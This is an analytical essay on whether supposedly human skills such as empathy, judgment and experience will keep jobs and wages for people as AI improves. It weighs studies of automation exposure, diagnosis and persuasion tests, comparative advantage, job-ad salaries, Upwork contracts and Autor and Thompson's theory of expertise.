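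Loaiza and Rigobon give the example of two students who apply to MIT with grade averages of 4.2 and 4.1. The first went to private school and Harvard summer camps. The second has a single mother with two jobs, went to public school and worked at weekends. Loaiza and Rigobon think a person may rightly prefer the second student, and that AI could not, because there are too few examples of such students to learn from. But they expect readers to reach this judgment from a few sentences of biography, which a language model can read too. The example does support the view that somebody has to decide how much a hard start should count, but that concerns who should decide rather than what models can do.

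To measure how much the listed skills matter at work, Loaiza and Rigobon grouped about 19,000 task descriptions from the US Labor Department's occupational database into 750 clusters of similar tasks. One cluster, for example, covers building sales websites in different occupations. According to MIT Sloan, they scored each cluster on its risk of automation, its potential for augmentation (complementary use), and how far it relies on the five groups (the EPOCH score). They then compared the scores with changes in American employment from 2016 to 2024.

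All five groups were associated with employment growth, hope most strongly and opinion next. According to an MIT Sloan press release (2025), tasks new to the database in 2024 also had higher EPOCH scores than older ones. Occupations with a high risk of automation tended to shrink, as did those with a high potential for augmentation. Loaiza and Rigobon attribute the second decline to higher productivity, because a firm whose staff do more with AI may need fewer of them. Using AI to complement their work may therefore not protect workers' jobs.

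*How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes its regressions as "non-causal." About six of the eight years came before ChatGPT, so the growth cannot mostly be a response to language models. Psychologists and childcare workers score high, and demand for them can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Loaiza also mentions that rich countries employ many senior managers, whose work scores high. The correlations are consistent with growth in this kind of work, but they cannot show that models are unable to do it.

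Wong (2026) notes in *The Skill Content of AI* that Loaiza and Rigobon used a language model to score the tasks. The scores reflect what that model took each task to require. It may be good at judging whether a task description mentions persuasion, but nobody checked the scores against what models can do. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, similarly objected that the EPOCH measure depends on a good comparison of AI and human capabilities, which he does not think exists yet.

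*Beyond the Screen*, an article on medical education, describes the EPOCH score as a measure of how likely a job is to be automated, and uses it to argue that trainee doctors need more time with patients. The score cannot show which parts of a doctor's work are safe from automation, though there are good reasons to teach doctors to talk to patients.

By May 2026, Rigobon's slides paired each of the five difficulties with an engineering technique for addressing it, such as building useful assumptions into a model so it can learn from small data. He noted that most of these techniques depend on people to set the limits or supply input. He still presented all the capabilities as human.

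### Tests of the supposedly human skills

Medical diagnosis is a hard test for the "opinion" group. It draws on critical thinking, causal reasoning and intuition, all on Rigobon's list, and rare diseases by definition have little data. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. According to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests as a doctor would, instead of receiving all the facts at once.

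Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the tool scored 80% and physicians 47%. Without reference materials, physicians got only 22% of the hard cases right, according to the Korean news report 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

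The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors. 박 points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult in a hospital, while the study tested generalists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the work was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better. Neither the doctors nor the system had to notice that a patient was hiding something. A specialist team might well have closed much of the gap, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are weak wherever cases are rare and judgment matters.

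Models have also become much better at long tasks, which bears on "grit" and "commitment" in the hope group. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. That was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software, and the longest ones have answers that can be checked, so the results are weak evidence about running a company or comforting a colleague. But employers who value grit usually want someone who will finish long, frustrating work, and a program can do that without grit.

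Progress also seems to be broad. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), a group at MIT, asked whether AI advances like a crashing wave, improving suddenly at a small set of tasks, or like a rising tide, improving steadily at many. Workers in the relevant jobs gave more than 17,000 ratings of models' work on over 3,000 text-based tasks, and the group found little evidence of crashing waves. Steady improvement gives workers more warning than a surge, but it also makes it less likely that some group of text-based skills will stay human.

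Researchers have also tested empathy, persuasion and creativity directly. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues reported in 2025 that people rated a model's written replies to strangers' troubles as more compassionate than replies from human volunteers and trained crisis workers. In an experiment published in a journal the same year, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online, some against another person and some against GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic personal facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side did better. Without those facts, it did about as well as people.

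Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared the creativity of language models with that of 100,000 people in a study published in 2026. The main test was to list ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. Some models scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model.

These are narrow tests. A kind paragraph is a small part of what a social worker does, a short debate between strangers is unlike a year-long negotiation, and listing unrelated words is very different from designing a campaign. The tests are also old for this field. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that the typical paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing.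 About half of the abstracts nevertheless stated conclusions about "AI" in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor caution that they do not know whether any particular result would change with a newer model. If a 2023 model already wrote comforting replies as well as crisis workers, later models probably can too. But a 2023 model's loss to creative people on a word test is a poor basis for planning a career, because newer models may do better.

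Two of the capabilities Rigobon calls human in the EPOCH list, critical thinking (under opinion) and communication (under empathy), are also among those most typical of exposed jobs. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) relates occupations' exposure to the basic skills they rely on. Writing, reading comprehension, critical thinking and speaking had the strongest links to exposure, and the regressions explained about 72% of the variation in exposure between occupations.

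Jadhav and Danve offer some evidence on the other side. The four models they tested scored lowest on the skills that exposed occupations demand most, which they take as a sign that AI is mostly helping people in those occupations rather than replacing them. An occupation can still count as exposed in this case, because a model can halve the time a report takes even if it would write a bad one alone. But the scores come from a text test of four models in early 2026, and developers work to raise low scores.

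### Wong's argument about first-hand experience

Wong, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, gives a better reason to think some skills will stay human, because it does not depend on the weaknesses of any particular model. Models learn from records such as documents, code and captioned pictures. Wong argues that certain abilities come from living through situations with something at stake, and that no record preserves this experience. A teacher notices the moment a student has shut down. A clinician who has accompanied many patients through bad news knows how to do it again. Notes and recordings capture what these people did, but not what they felt and noticed. Wong says this is a claim about data and does not depend on any view of consciousness.

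Wong calls this ability first-personal skill, and calls skill learned from records distributional skill. The model in the paper combines them in one formula for the output of a task:

q = [α_D · s_D^((σ−1)/σ) + α_H · s_H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here s_D is distributional skill and s_H is first-personal skill. The weights α_D and α_H, which add up to 1, give the importance of each skill, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other, as when a customer with a billing question gets the right answer and doesn't mind that nobody sympathised. When it is below 1, both skills are needed, as when a doctor explaining a cancer diagnosis has to be correct and also able to read the patient.

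Wong sets s_H for AI at exactly zero. For example, suppose both weights are one half, a person has 1 unit of each skill, and a machine has 8 units of distributional skill.

| Worker | Output when skills can replace each other (σ = 2) | Output when each needs the other (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 |
| Machine, first-personal skill 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Machine, first-personal skill 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
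| Machine, first-personal skill 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

A machine with no first-personal skill takes over the billing questions but produces nothing in the cancer conversation, however much computing power it has. Wong calls tasks like the cancer conversation a permanent human domain. As AI gets cheaper, spending shifts towards these tasks, and the price of first-personal skill rises because one person can attend to only one patient at a time.

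In Wong's main simulation, the real wage for first-personal skill eventually reaches about 4.5 times its level before AI. The wage for distributional skill falls by about 6% early on, then rises to about 3.3 times its old level because the remaining human tasks also need knowledge. These gains depend heavily on the share of tasks that is permanently human. The first-personal wage rises 2.6-fold if that share is 65% and about 15-fold if it is 25%, though Wong warns against taking the 15-fold figure as a precise prediction. Distributional skill gains more than first-personal skill if the permanently human tasks rely mainly on book knowledge and need only a little first-personal skill.

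In Wong's model, these skills stay human permanently only if machines have no first-personal skill at all. In the table, a machine with a tenth of a person's first-personal skill produces a fifth of the person's output in the cancer conversation. The model gives each task to whoever produces more per dollar, so the machine would get the job if it cost a twentieth as much as the person. If machines had any first-personal skill, they would eventually get every task once computing became cheap enough. Real patients would object, since five clumsy conversations don't add up to one good one, which is a reason to think cost matters less than the formula implies. The remaining obstacle would then be the quality of the machine's work, which can improve.

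Zero seems too low, because records contain a great deal about what clinicians said and how patients answered, even if they don't contain what clinicians felt. Developers also train models on people's reactions to the models' own replies, which show what comforts and persuades. A model could learn from such data to say the right thing without having anything like the clinician's experience, and the compassion ratings suggest that roughly this happened with written replies. Wong's argument is stronger for things that are seldom recorded, such as a patient's posture before anyone has spoken, though cameras and microphones in consulting rooms would weaken it there too.

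Wong's evidence is weaker than the theory. Wong cites IKEA, which introduced a chatbot that came to resolve about 47% of customer inquiries, and retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants. This is a good example of a company finding new work for people. But IKEA made that decision with the chatbots of the early 2020s, and a remote design consultation consists of conversation, pictures and product knowledge, which newer models may also be able to handle.

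In a 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, consultants worked on a task that combined an executive's interview with company data. Those using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. Wong attributes this to context that a model trained on text cannot reconstruct. Interviews and company data are both records, though, so the failure may reflect a limit of GPT-4 rather than of all models.

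Wong also found that, across 746 occupations, those with more caring, negotiating and coaching had higher exposure on standard measures, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.54. When Wong controlled for the jobs' intellectual complexity, the link nearly disappeared on one measure and weakened on the others. Registered nurses and primary school teachers therefore have exposure scores similar to those of office clerks and paralegals, though their work is very different. This is a reason to be careful with exposure figures, but it does not show that nurses are safe. Customer service representatives also score high on dealing with people, and IKEA's chatbot took over their work. In Wong's terms their skills can replace each other, but Wong assumes rather than measures which tasks are of this type.

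Wong argues that measurement is difficult because a benchmark needs a right answer written down beforehand, and a conversation with a grieving person has none. So the tasks hardest to automate would also be the hardest to test. That may be true, but it also makes the theory difficult to refute, since any task a model succeeds at can be reclassified as one that never needed first-personal skill. A fairer test than a benchmark would be to have people judge the conversations they took part in, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a model.

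### What a person's day is worth

Even if all these arguments fail and machines become better than people at everything, there may still be work for people because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker gives up to do a task. For example, a machine might be able to write 100 reports or give 50 consultations in a day, while a person can write 10 reports or give 8 consultations.

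| | Reports per day | Consultations per day | Reports given up for one consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |

The machine is ten times better than the person at reports and about six times better at consultations. But in the time one consultation takes, the machine could write 2 reports and the person only 1.25, so the person has the comparative advantage in consulting. A firm that needs 8 consultations loses 16 reports if the machine gives them and 10 if the person does, so it gains 6 reports by employing the person for consultations. Susskind calls this a general equilibrium limit because it appears once prices and wages have adjusted throughout the economy.

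This shows only that there is something useful for the person to do. If a machine-day costs $50, a machine consultation costs $1. No client would pay the person more than that for the same service, so the person could earn at most $8 a day from consultations, or at most $5 from writing reports at 50 cents each. Consultations are the better job, as comparative advantage implies, but the person couldn't live on the pay. If the law set a minimum wage above $8 a day, or if a desk and a supervisor cost more than that, nobody would hire them.

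The most a person's day can be worth depends on the price of machine time. If computing were so scarce that a machine-day cost $1,000, a consultation would cost $20 and the person's day would be worth up to $160. If a machine-day cost $5, the person's day would be worth at most 80 cents. Making the machine ten times better at both tasks lowers this cap as much as cutting the machine's price to a tenth, and does not change the comparative advantage.

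Comparative advantage does not always favour the more human-sounding job either. Suppose a new machine still writes 100 reports a day but can give 90 consultations. It now gives up only 1.11 reports for each consultation, while the person gives up 1.25. The person should switch to writing reports, for at most $5 a day. Someone who had trained for years as a consultant because "people will always be better with people" would have prepared for the wrong task, even though consulting was still what they did best relative to other people.

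The $8 cap applies because the machine can give the consultation alone. If a consultation needed both a person and a machine, the machine would make the person's time more productive, and abundant machines would push the person's pay up. This is what happens in Wong's permanent human domain. So the wage depends on whether machines can do the task without people, which comparative advantage was supposed to let us ignore.

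Economists have not settled which case is more likely. In some of Susskind's models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall to zero. In other models, wages hold up as long as the economy keeps creating new tasks in which people have the advantage. *Don't write off human labor yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts Anton Korinek, an economist who has modelled a future in which the value of labour falls below what people need to live on, with David Autor, an economist who studies the new jobs that technology has created over time.

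### When buyers want a person

The only work left in Korinek's scenario is what he calls "nostalgic" work, for which employers hire people simply because they are people. Susskind's preference limits include the same kind of work. Susskind says people may prefer it because they find beauty in the fact that a human being made something, enjoy watching a person achieve something difficult, or want someone to feel what they are going through.

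Chess shows that people can still value a human skill after machines surpass it. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years Kasparov hoped that a person working with a machine would remain better than the machine alone, but it is no longer clear that human players add anything. Yet chess is more popular than ever, because people want to watch people play. Few people earn a living from it, though, and spectators prefer to watch the best players, so their interest does little for the average player.

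Klarna, a payments company, used AI in customer service and then received complaints. Loaiza told MIT Sloan that people who are frustrated about money "want to talk to a human". But Klarna's system reportedly stuck to its script and struggled with nuance, so customers may have wanted a person only because the system couldn't solve their problem. If so, a better system would satisfy them.

Experiments can separate the two by showing people identical work under different labels. Matan Rubin and colleagues tested empathy this way in 2025, in nine studies with more than 6,000 people. All the supportive replies came from a model, yet readers found them more empathic when they believed a person had written them. Like the auctions in which bidders offered less for art involving AI, this is good evidence that people care who did the work. Susskind's explanation is that machines can already recognise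 an emotion, in many cases better than people do, but nothing suggests they share it, and a dying person may want somebody who does.

Loaiza and Rigobon ask readers to imagine that Google tells them, correctly, that they have an aggressive bone cancer and should have an arm amputated. Almost nobody would act on that alone, and most would agree to the amputation only after two doctors had told them the same thing. Loaiza and Rigobon conclude that trust comes from the process rather than the answer.

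That was a reasonable reading in 2025, when a patient had good grounds to doubt the machine's answer. The Microsoft study makes it harder to defend. If the simulation's results carried over to patients, the system would correctly diagnose 83 of 100 very hard cases and a generalist 36. Patients who insisted on the generalist's opinion would be accepting 47 more wrong diagnoses in every 100. Some would, but most people's preference for a human doctor probably has a limit, as their preference for live music at weddings does. Susskind doubts that anyone would prefer the human process no matter how good the alternative became, and thinks people might develop a taste for work by machines.

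Patients could get the diagnosis from an AI system and still have a person explain it, sit with them and help them decide what to do. Doctors' bedside skills would stay in demand, but doctors would no longer need much of what they now spend years learning. It would also be unclear whether the person at the bedside needs to be a doctor or earn a doctor's salary.

### When people think a person ought to decide

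Moral limits differ from preferences because their defenders think everybody should respect them, including customers who would rather have the machine. Susskind's examples include firing weapons, passing sentence and making life-or-death medical decisions. He reports that some philosophers hold that only rational beings can make moral judgments. Others say only a person can be held responsible, which is close to Tobi Lütke's reason for keeping engineers involved at Shopify. Still others think a defendant is owed judgment by a fellow human being.

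Criminal sentencing is a hard test of all of these. Suppose a model gave more consistent sentences than judges, explained them more clearly, and led to fewer people reoffending. Anyone who wanted human judges because they are fairer or easier to understand would have to change their mind. Susskind thinks arguments of that kind must fail once machines perform well enough. Someone who believes people have a right to be judged by a person could still want human judges, but would have to accept more unjust sentences. It is uncertain how many voters would accept that, and their views shape the law.

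Even a moral limit that holds may protect little work. A law can require a judge to decide each case or only to sign each decision. A judge who hears five cases a day might sign fifty decisions drafted by a model, so a court could obey the second kind of law with a tenth of the judges. The same applies to doctors, engineers and lawyers who take responsibility for a machine's work. The number of jobs depends on how much attention the rule demands and whether anyone checks that the person gave it. No such rule covers most of a junior copywriter's work, and it would be hard to argue for one, since a model wrongs nobody by writing a product description.

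## Whether employers pay more for human skills

Premise 5 of the human-skills argument is that employers will pay for human skills. Work can stay with people and still pay badly, like the consultations at $8 a day. Supporters usually cite the skills requested in job advertisements, but these requests don't show whether employers pay more for those skills. Researchers can check this using the salaries stated in some advertisements, along with wage records and freelance platforms, which show what people earn and whom clients hire.

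### What employers ask for

In *Complement or substitute?* (2024), Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues studied nearly 30 million job advertisements posted in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand between 2018 and 2024. They counted a vacancy as an AI job if it listed at least one specific AI skill, such as prompt engineering or experience with chatbots. They used earlier research to draw up seven groups of skills they expected to complement AI, including analytical thinking, resilience, ethics and working with others. They also listed four groups they expected AI to replace, such as customer service and office administration.

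In 4.5 million American job advertisements, employers asked for five of the seven groups of complementary skills more often for AI jobs than for other jobs, after controlling for experience, education, industry and occupation. The exceptions were ethics and digital literacy. The odds that an advertisement listed at least one complementary skill were about 20% higher for AI jobs overall, and more than twice as high in both sales and office administration. American companies that advertised any AI job also asked for complementary skills about 6 percentage points more often in their other vacancies. Mäkelä and colleagues concede that companies that hire for AI may be ones that would have wanted these skills anyway.

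The results also depend on how the researchers sorted the skills. They count an advertisement as asking for resilience if it mentions any of seven terms, and the most common is "tactfulness", which appears about twice as often as "resilience". Their list of skills that AI replaces includes customer service, which accounts for most of the fall in demand for the skills on that list. Employers who adopt AI therefore seem to be asking for more teamwork and problem-solving but less customer service, even though patience with customers is close to what many advocates mean by a human skill.

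Employers may also ask for things in advertisements that the job does not need. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, used the US Labor Department's occupational database rather than advertisements. In it, workers report how important each of about 120 abilities, skills and fields of knowledge is to their job, and what level of each the job requires. The paper compared 2011 with 2025 and measured each capability's exposure to AI by models' scores on tests that resemble it and by the number of AI publications about it.

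Within an occupation, the required level rose more for the capabilities that were more exposed. This fits poorly with the human-skills argument, which implies that employers will need less of whatever machines do well. Deductive reasoning and reading comprehension are among the most exposed capabilities on the test-based measure. On the publication-based measure, exposure was associated with little change or a decline in the required level of critical thinking and of judgment and decision-making, which advocates favour, but the test-based measure did not clearly show the same pattern.

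Occupations as a whole moved the other way, and the more exposed ones came to need a narrower range of capabilities. Cantarella and colleagues connect this with deskilling, a fall in the skill that jobs require. In an occupation 0.25 higher on the 0–1 exposure scale, overall requirements fell by about 3.5 percentage points on one measure and 6.5 on the other.

These patterns cover fourteen years, mostly before ChatGPT, and the publication count is a crude measure that ranks stamina as the most exposed capability. When Cantarella and colleagues looked only at the level of each capability a job requires, and not at its importance, the rise within occupations shrank on one measure and vanished on the other. Their study does not cover pay. A job that needs more of a few abilities could pay more because fewer people qualify, or less because the abilities it no longer needs were the rare ones.

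### What the same advertisements pay

Mäkelä and colleagues compared posted salaries in 9,990 American advertisements for AI jobs to test whether those that asked for a given group of skills offered more than those that didn't. They allowed for the same differences as before.

| Skills requested | Asked for more often in AI jobs | Posted salary when requested |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Yes | 5% higher |
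| Working with others | Yes | No difference |
| Technical proficiency | Yes | 3% lower (could be chance) |
| Analytical thinking | Yes | 4% lower |
| Self-efficiency, such as self-motivation | Yes | 6% lower |
| Ethics | No | 1% higher (could be chance) |
| Digital literacy | No | About 10% lower |
| Any of the seven | Yes | 4% lower |

On an $80,000 job, the premium for resilience is about $4,000 a year. It is the only statistically significant premium in the table, and three of the other groups were associated with significantly lower pay. Mäkelä and colleagues nevertheless report "meaningful wage premiums" in their abstract, particularly in managerial, sales and finance jobs. They had too few advertisements to run separate regressions for those occupations. For management and for business and finance, they instead show salary charts that do not adjust for differences in experience or education.

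The lower figures for analytical thinking may reflect the kinds of jobs that ask for it rather than its value to employers. Employers may list mostly technical requirements when advertising for a rare specialist, and use phrases like "problem solver" and "self-motivated" for more ordinary posts. The figures for resilience need the same caution, because employers may ask for tact and tenacity mainly in posts that already carry more responsibility.

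Each additional year of experience that an advertisement required was associated with a posted salary about 10% higher, twice the premium for resilience.

### Pay for experience

Supporters of the human-skills argument could take this as good news, because people gain much of their judgment and know-how through experience. In early 2026, Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, examined in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* whether the reward for experience affects what happens to wages in exposed occupations.

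Since the autumn of 2022, employment in computer systems design had fallen by 5%, but average weekly wages there had risen by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. If AI were simply replacing these workers, their wages should have fallen too. Davis found no relation between exposure to AI and wage growth across 205 occupations.

Davis then calculated an experience premium for each occupation, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds entry-level pay. The median was 40%. The premium was under 10% for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners, and over 100% for lawyers, credit analysts and marketing specialists. The effect of exposure on wages depended on this premium. One standard deviation more exposure went with wage growth that was 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations with no premium, almost unchanged at the median premium, and about 0.2 points higher at the 90th percentile.

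Davis concludes that returns to experience are rising in occupations exposed to AI, because AI replaces textbook knowledge and complements know-how. But the effects are small. On a salary of $60,000, an extra 0.2 percentage points of wage growth is worth $120 in the first year.

The data show that wages grew slightly faster in exposed occupations where the premium was already high. They do not show whether the premium rose, because Davis calculated it only once for each occupation. A change in who has a job could also produce this pattern. Suppose an occupation employs ten juniors at $50,000 and ten seniors at $100,000, so the average wage is $75,000. If firms hire fewer juniors and only six remain, the average rises to $81,250 without anyone getting a raise. Where juniors and seniors earn the same, losing four juniors leaves the average unchanged. Fewer young people are entering exposed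 occupations, so this change in the workforce probably explains some of the extra wage growth. The ADP payroll data, which can separate age groups, showed little change in base pay with exposure.

Experience also includes more than human skills. A lawyer with twenty years' practice may be better with anxious clients, but also knows more law and more judges. The wage data cannot show which of these the firm is paying for.

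### Freelancers and the shift towards price

Freelance platforms offer a clearer test, because clients choose among many people and can see their qualifications and prices. If premise 5 is right, clients with access to AI should still pay more for a better-qualified person. If AI leads to commoditisation, they should care less about qualifications and more about price. Several of the Bangladeshi freelancers Hasan interviewed reported this shift.

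In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), Siddiq and Zhang tested this using 2.26 million Upwork contracts that 49,610 freelancers won between January 2021 and March 2026. They sorted what clients could see into four blocks: self-presentation (title, description and listed skills), credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), reputation (ratings, badges and written feedback) and hourly rate. They treated the first three as signals of human capital.

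A statistical model then predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win in a quarter. To divide the prediction among the blocks, Siddiq and Zhang used Shapley values, which average the difference a block makes over every order in which one could add it to the model. For example, suppose a model with no information predicts 2 contracts for everyone. For one freelancer it predicts 4 when it includes the profile, 3 when it includes the price, and 6 when it includes both. Adding the profile raises the prediction by 2 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. The value for price is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. Together they make up the whole rise from 2 to 6. With Siddiq and Zhang's four blocks,

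ŷ = ȳ + φ_S + φ_C + φ_R + φ_P

where ŷ is the demand predicted for one freelancer, ȳ is the average for that quarter, and the φ terms are the contributions of self-presentation, credentials, reputation and price.

Siddiq and Zhang compared changes after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed trade, translation, with changes in a trade with no exposure.

| Change in the most exposed trade, relative to an unexposed one | October 2022 to March 2026 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
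|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | –7.0% | –9.6% |
| Contribution of the three human capital blocks | –7.8% | –10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong human capital signals over the rest | –6.2% | –10.3% |
| Lead of higher-priced freelancers over lower-priced ones | –3.2% (could be chance) | –7.9% |

The fall in the human capital blocks is weaker evidence than it looks. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that because the contributions must add up to predicted demand, at least one must fall when demand for translators falls. A profile also reveals its owner's trade, so lower demand for translation would reduce the contribution of a profile headed "legal translator" even if clients still picked the best-qualified translator every time.

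The narrowing leads in the last two rows fit commoditisation better, because demand moved towards cheap freelancers. If clients had started to treat a high price as a mark of quality, now that profiles are easier to polish, demand would have moved towards expensive ones.

Siddiq and Zhang checked these results by shuffling the exposure scores among 102 job categories 2,000 times. For the final year, about 17% of shuffles produced a change in the human capital lead as large as the real one, and 12% did so for the price lead. Only 0.5% produced both. The evidence for commoditisation therefore depends on the two changes happening together.

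Siddiq and Zhang took their exposure scores from the Eloundou ratings, which the payroll study also uses. The ratings date from the early days of ChatGPT, and Siddiq and Zhang counted only tasks that a language model can speed up without extra software. Translation scores 0.8 and copywriting 0.615, while software development scores 0.053 and graphic design zero. Models now write a great deal of code and produce images on request, so AI has probably affected some of the trades that served as the unexposed comparison. If so, the true shift is larger than the estimates. Siddiq and Zhang also had to use profiles as they stood in March 2026, so they could not see freelancers who had closed their accounts.

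The results seem to conflict with Cui and colleagues' finding that reputation mattered more on Freelancer.com once AI-written letters had spread. But that change hardly affected hiring decisions, and their data stop in September 2023, whereas the changes in the Upwork data are largest in the final year.

Siddiq and Zhang cite a 2024 study by Xiang Hui and colleagues, which found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost work and earnings after AI tools came out, and that top freelancers, despite their strong records, lost more than others. They also cite a 2025 study by Ozge Demirci and colleagues, which found that clients posted fewer of the kinds of jobs that are easiest to automate. Earlier research on these platforms found that clients often start with cheap freelancers and turn to reputable ones after a bad result. If clients were learning the same lesson about AI-assisted work,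 the shift towards choosing on price should have begun to fade, but it was still growing after more than three years.

A freelance client usually pays for one finished product, such as a translated document, and may never speak to the person who made it. Siddiq and Zhang think such work may be especially prone to commoditisation, though they expect something similar could happen in ordinary employment.

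### Why automation raises pay in some jobs and lowers it in others

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, offer a theory that allows for both rising pay for experience and falling rewards for qualifications. They define expertise as the ability to do a task that not everybody can do. Expertise earns extra pay and keeps people without it out of the occupation. They also assume that a worker has to do all the tasks in a job that remain after automation, because splitting them up is awkward. Professionals file their own travel receipts, for example, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

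The effect of automation then depends on which tasks it removes. If a machine takes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder, fewer people can do it, and pay rises. If it takes the hard tasks, more people can do what remains, and pay falls. Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking prices and kept the counting and shelving. The wages in the table are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

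| | Employed in 1980 | Employed in 2018 | Wage in 1980 | Wage in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The same reasoning applies to copywriters. Suppose a city has forty, each earning $30 an hour. Their job has four tasks that take equal time: drafting copy that sells, proofreading it to the client's house style, loading it onto the client's website and getting the client's approval. Only drafting takes rare ability. Suppose also that pay is the agencies' only cost, and that each 1% cut in the price of copy brings in about 1.7% more orders.

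If a model takes over proofreading, copywriters spend a third of their time drafting instead of a quarter. Eight of the 40 had relied on careful proofreading and do not write well enough to keep their jobs. Each of the other 32 produces a third more, so the city's output rises by about 7%, and agencies have to cut prices by about 4% to sell it all. An hour of a copywriter's time brings in 28% more, and agencies competing for the 32 raise their pay to about $38.50 an hour.

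If the model takes over drafting instead, several hundred people in the city can do the rest of the job and will do it for $22 an hour. Each worker again produces a third more, so the labour cost of a piece of copy falls by 45%. Orders rise to about 2.8 times their old level, and agencies employ about 83 people to fill them.

| | Before | Model does the proofreading | Model does the drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
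| Copywriters employed | 40 | 32 | About 83 |
| Hourly pay | $30 | About $38.50 | $22 |

In either case the model does a quarter of the job, so an exposure measure that counts tasks would give the same score. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) also use an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks and give the same directions for pay and employment, except that employment may hold steady when easy tasks are automated and pay may hold steady when hard ones are. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) points out that the influx of newly qualified workers can lower pay even though automation has made everyone more productive.

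Taxi driving is an example of a job that lost its hard task. Thompson told MIT Sloan that drivers' knowledge of local streets "was a real differentiator" before satellite navigation. According to the MIT slides, taxi drivers' employment grew 209% between 2000 and 2018, though ride-hailing apps must account for some of that growth.

To test the theory more widely, Autor and Thompson followed 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They rated a task as expert if its description used uncommon words specific to a field, and compared lists of tasks from 1977 and 2018 to see which had disappeared. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that lost tasks requiring less expertise, while the reverse tended to happen in occupations that lost expert tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that an occupation like accounting clerk might also have shrunk because each clerk got through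 more work and employers needed only so much bookkeeping. The data end before language models came into wide use, so they support the theory but don't show whether these models mostly remove expert tasks or easier ones.

For premise 5, the theory adds a condition that advocates of human skills often leave out. Pay rises only if most other people, as well as machines, can't do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson treat greeting customers as a generic task that nearly everyone can do without training. A copywriter left with only friendly phone calls would be in the $22 column, however human the calls were. Someone who can negotiate with a hostile regulator, like the lawyers in Gilman's judgment economy, has a better chance of being in the $38.50 column. Autor and Thompson's measure does little to identify such skills, since "calm a frightened patient" contains no uncommon words and would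 probably rate as easy.

The theory also suggests why junior and senior workers in the same office may fare differently. Davis points out that textbook tasks are the expert part of a new graduate's job but the inexpert part of an experienced colleague's. A model that drafts standard contracts therefore automates the hardest task a junior lawyer does, but only the easiest part of a partner's work.

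But the theory predicts that employment will grow where machines take the hard tasks. Instead, employment of young people in exposed American occupations has fallen, as have Upwork contracts in exposed trades. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that Autor and Thompson assume workers in the occupation still do whatever tasks remain. A law firm can instead give a junior's remaining tasks to a partner, and a client who used to hire a translator can paste the document into a model and edit the result. In the copywriting example, the agencies' clients could collect their own approvals, in which case the 83 jobs at $22 would not exist.

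### When a tool makes a task easier

A model can also lower the value of a skill without taking over any task. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification, meaning that a technology lowers the skill that a task needs while a person goes on doing it. In their model, the amount a worker gets done on a task that machines can't do is

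y = ℓ · γ · f(h, r)

where ℓ is the share of the worker's time that goes to the task, γ is how productive people in general are at it, and f measures how well the worker's skills, h, match the skills required, r. Ordinary productivity gains raise γ for everyone. Simplification lowers r, which helps mainly those who fell short.

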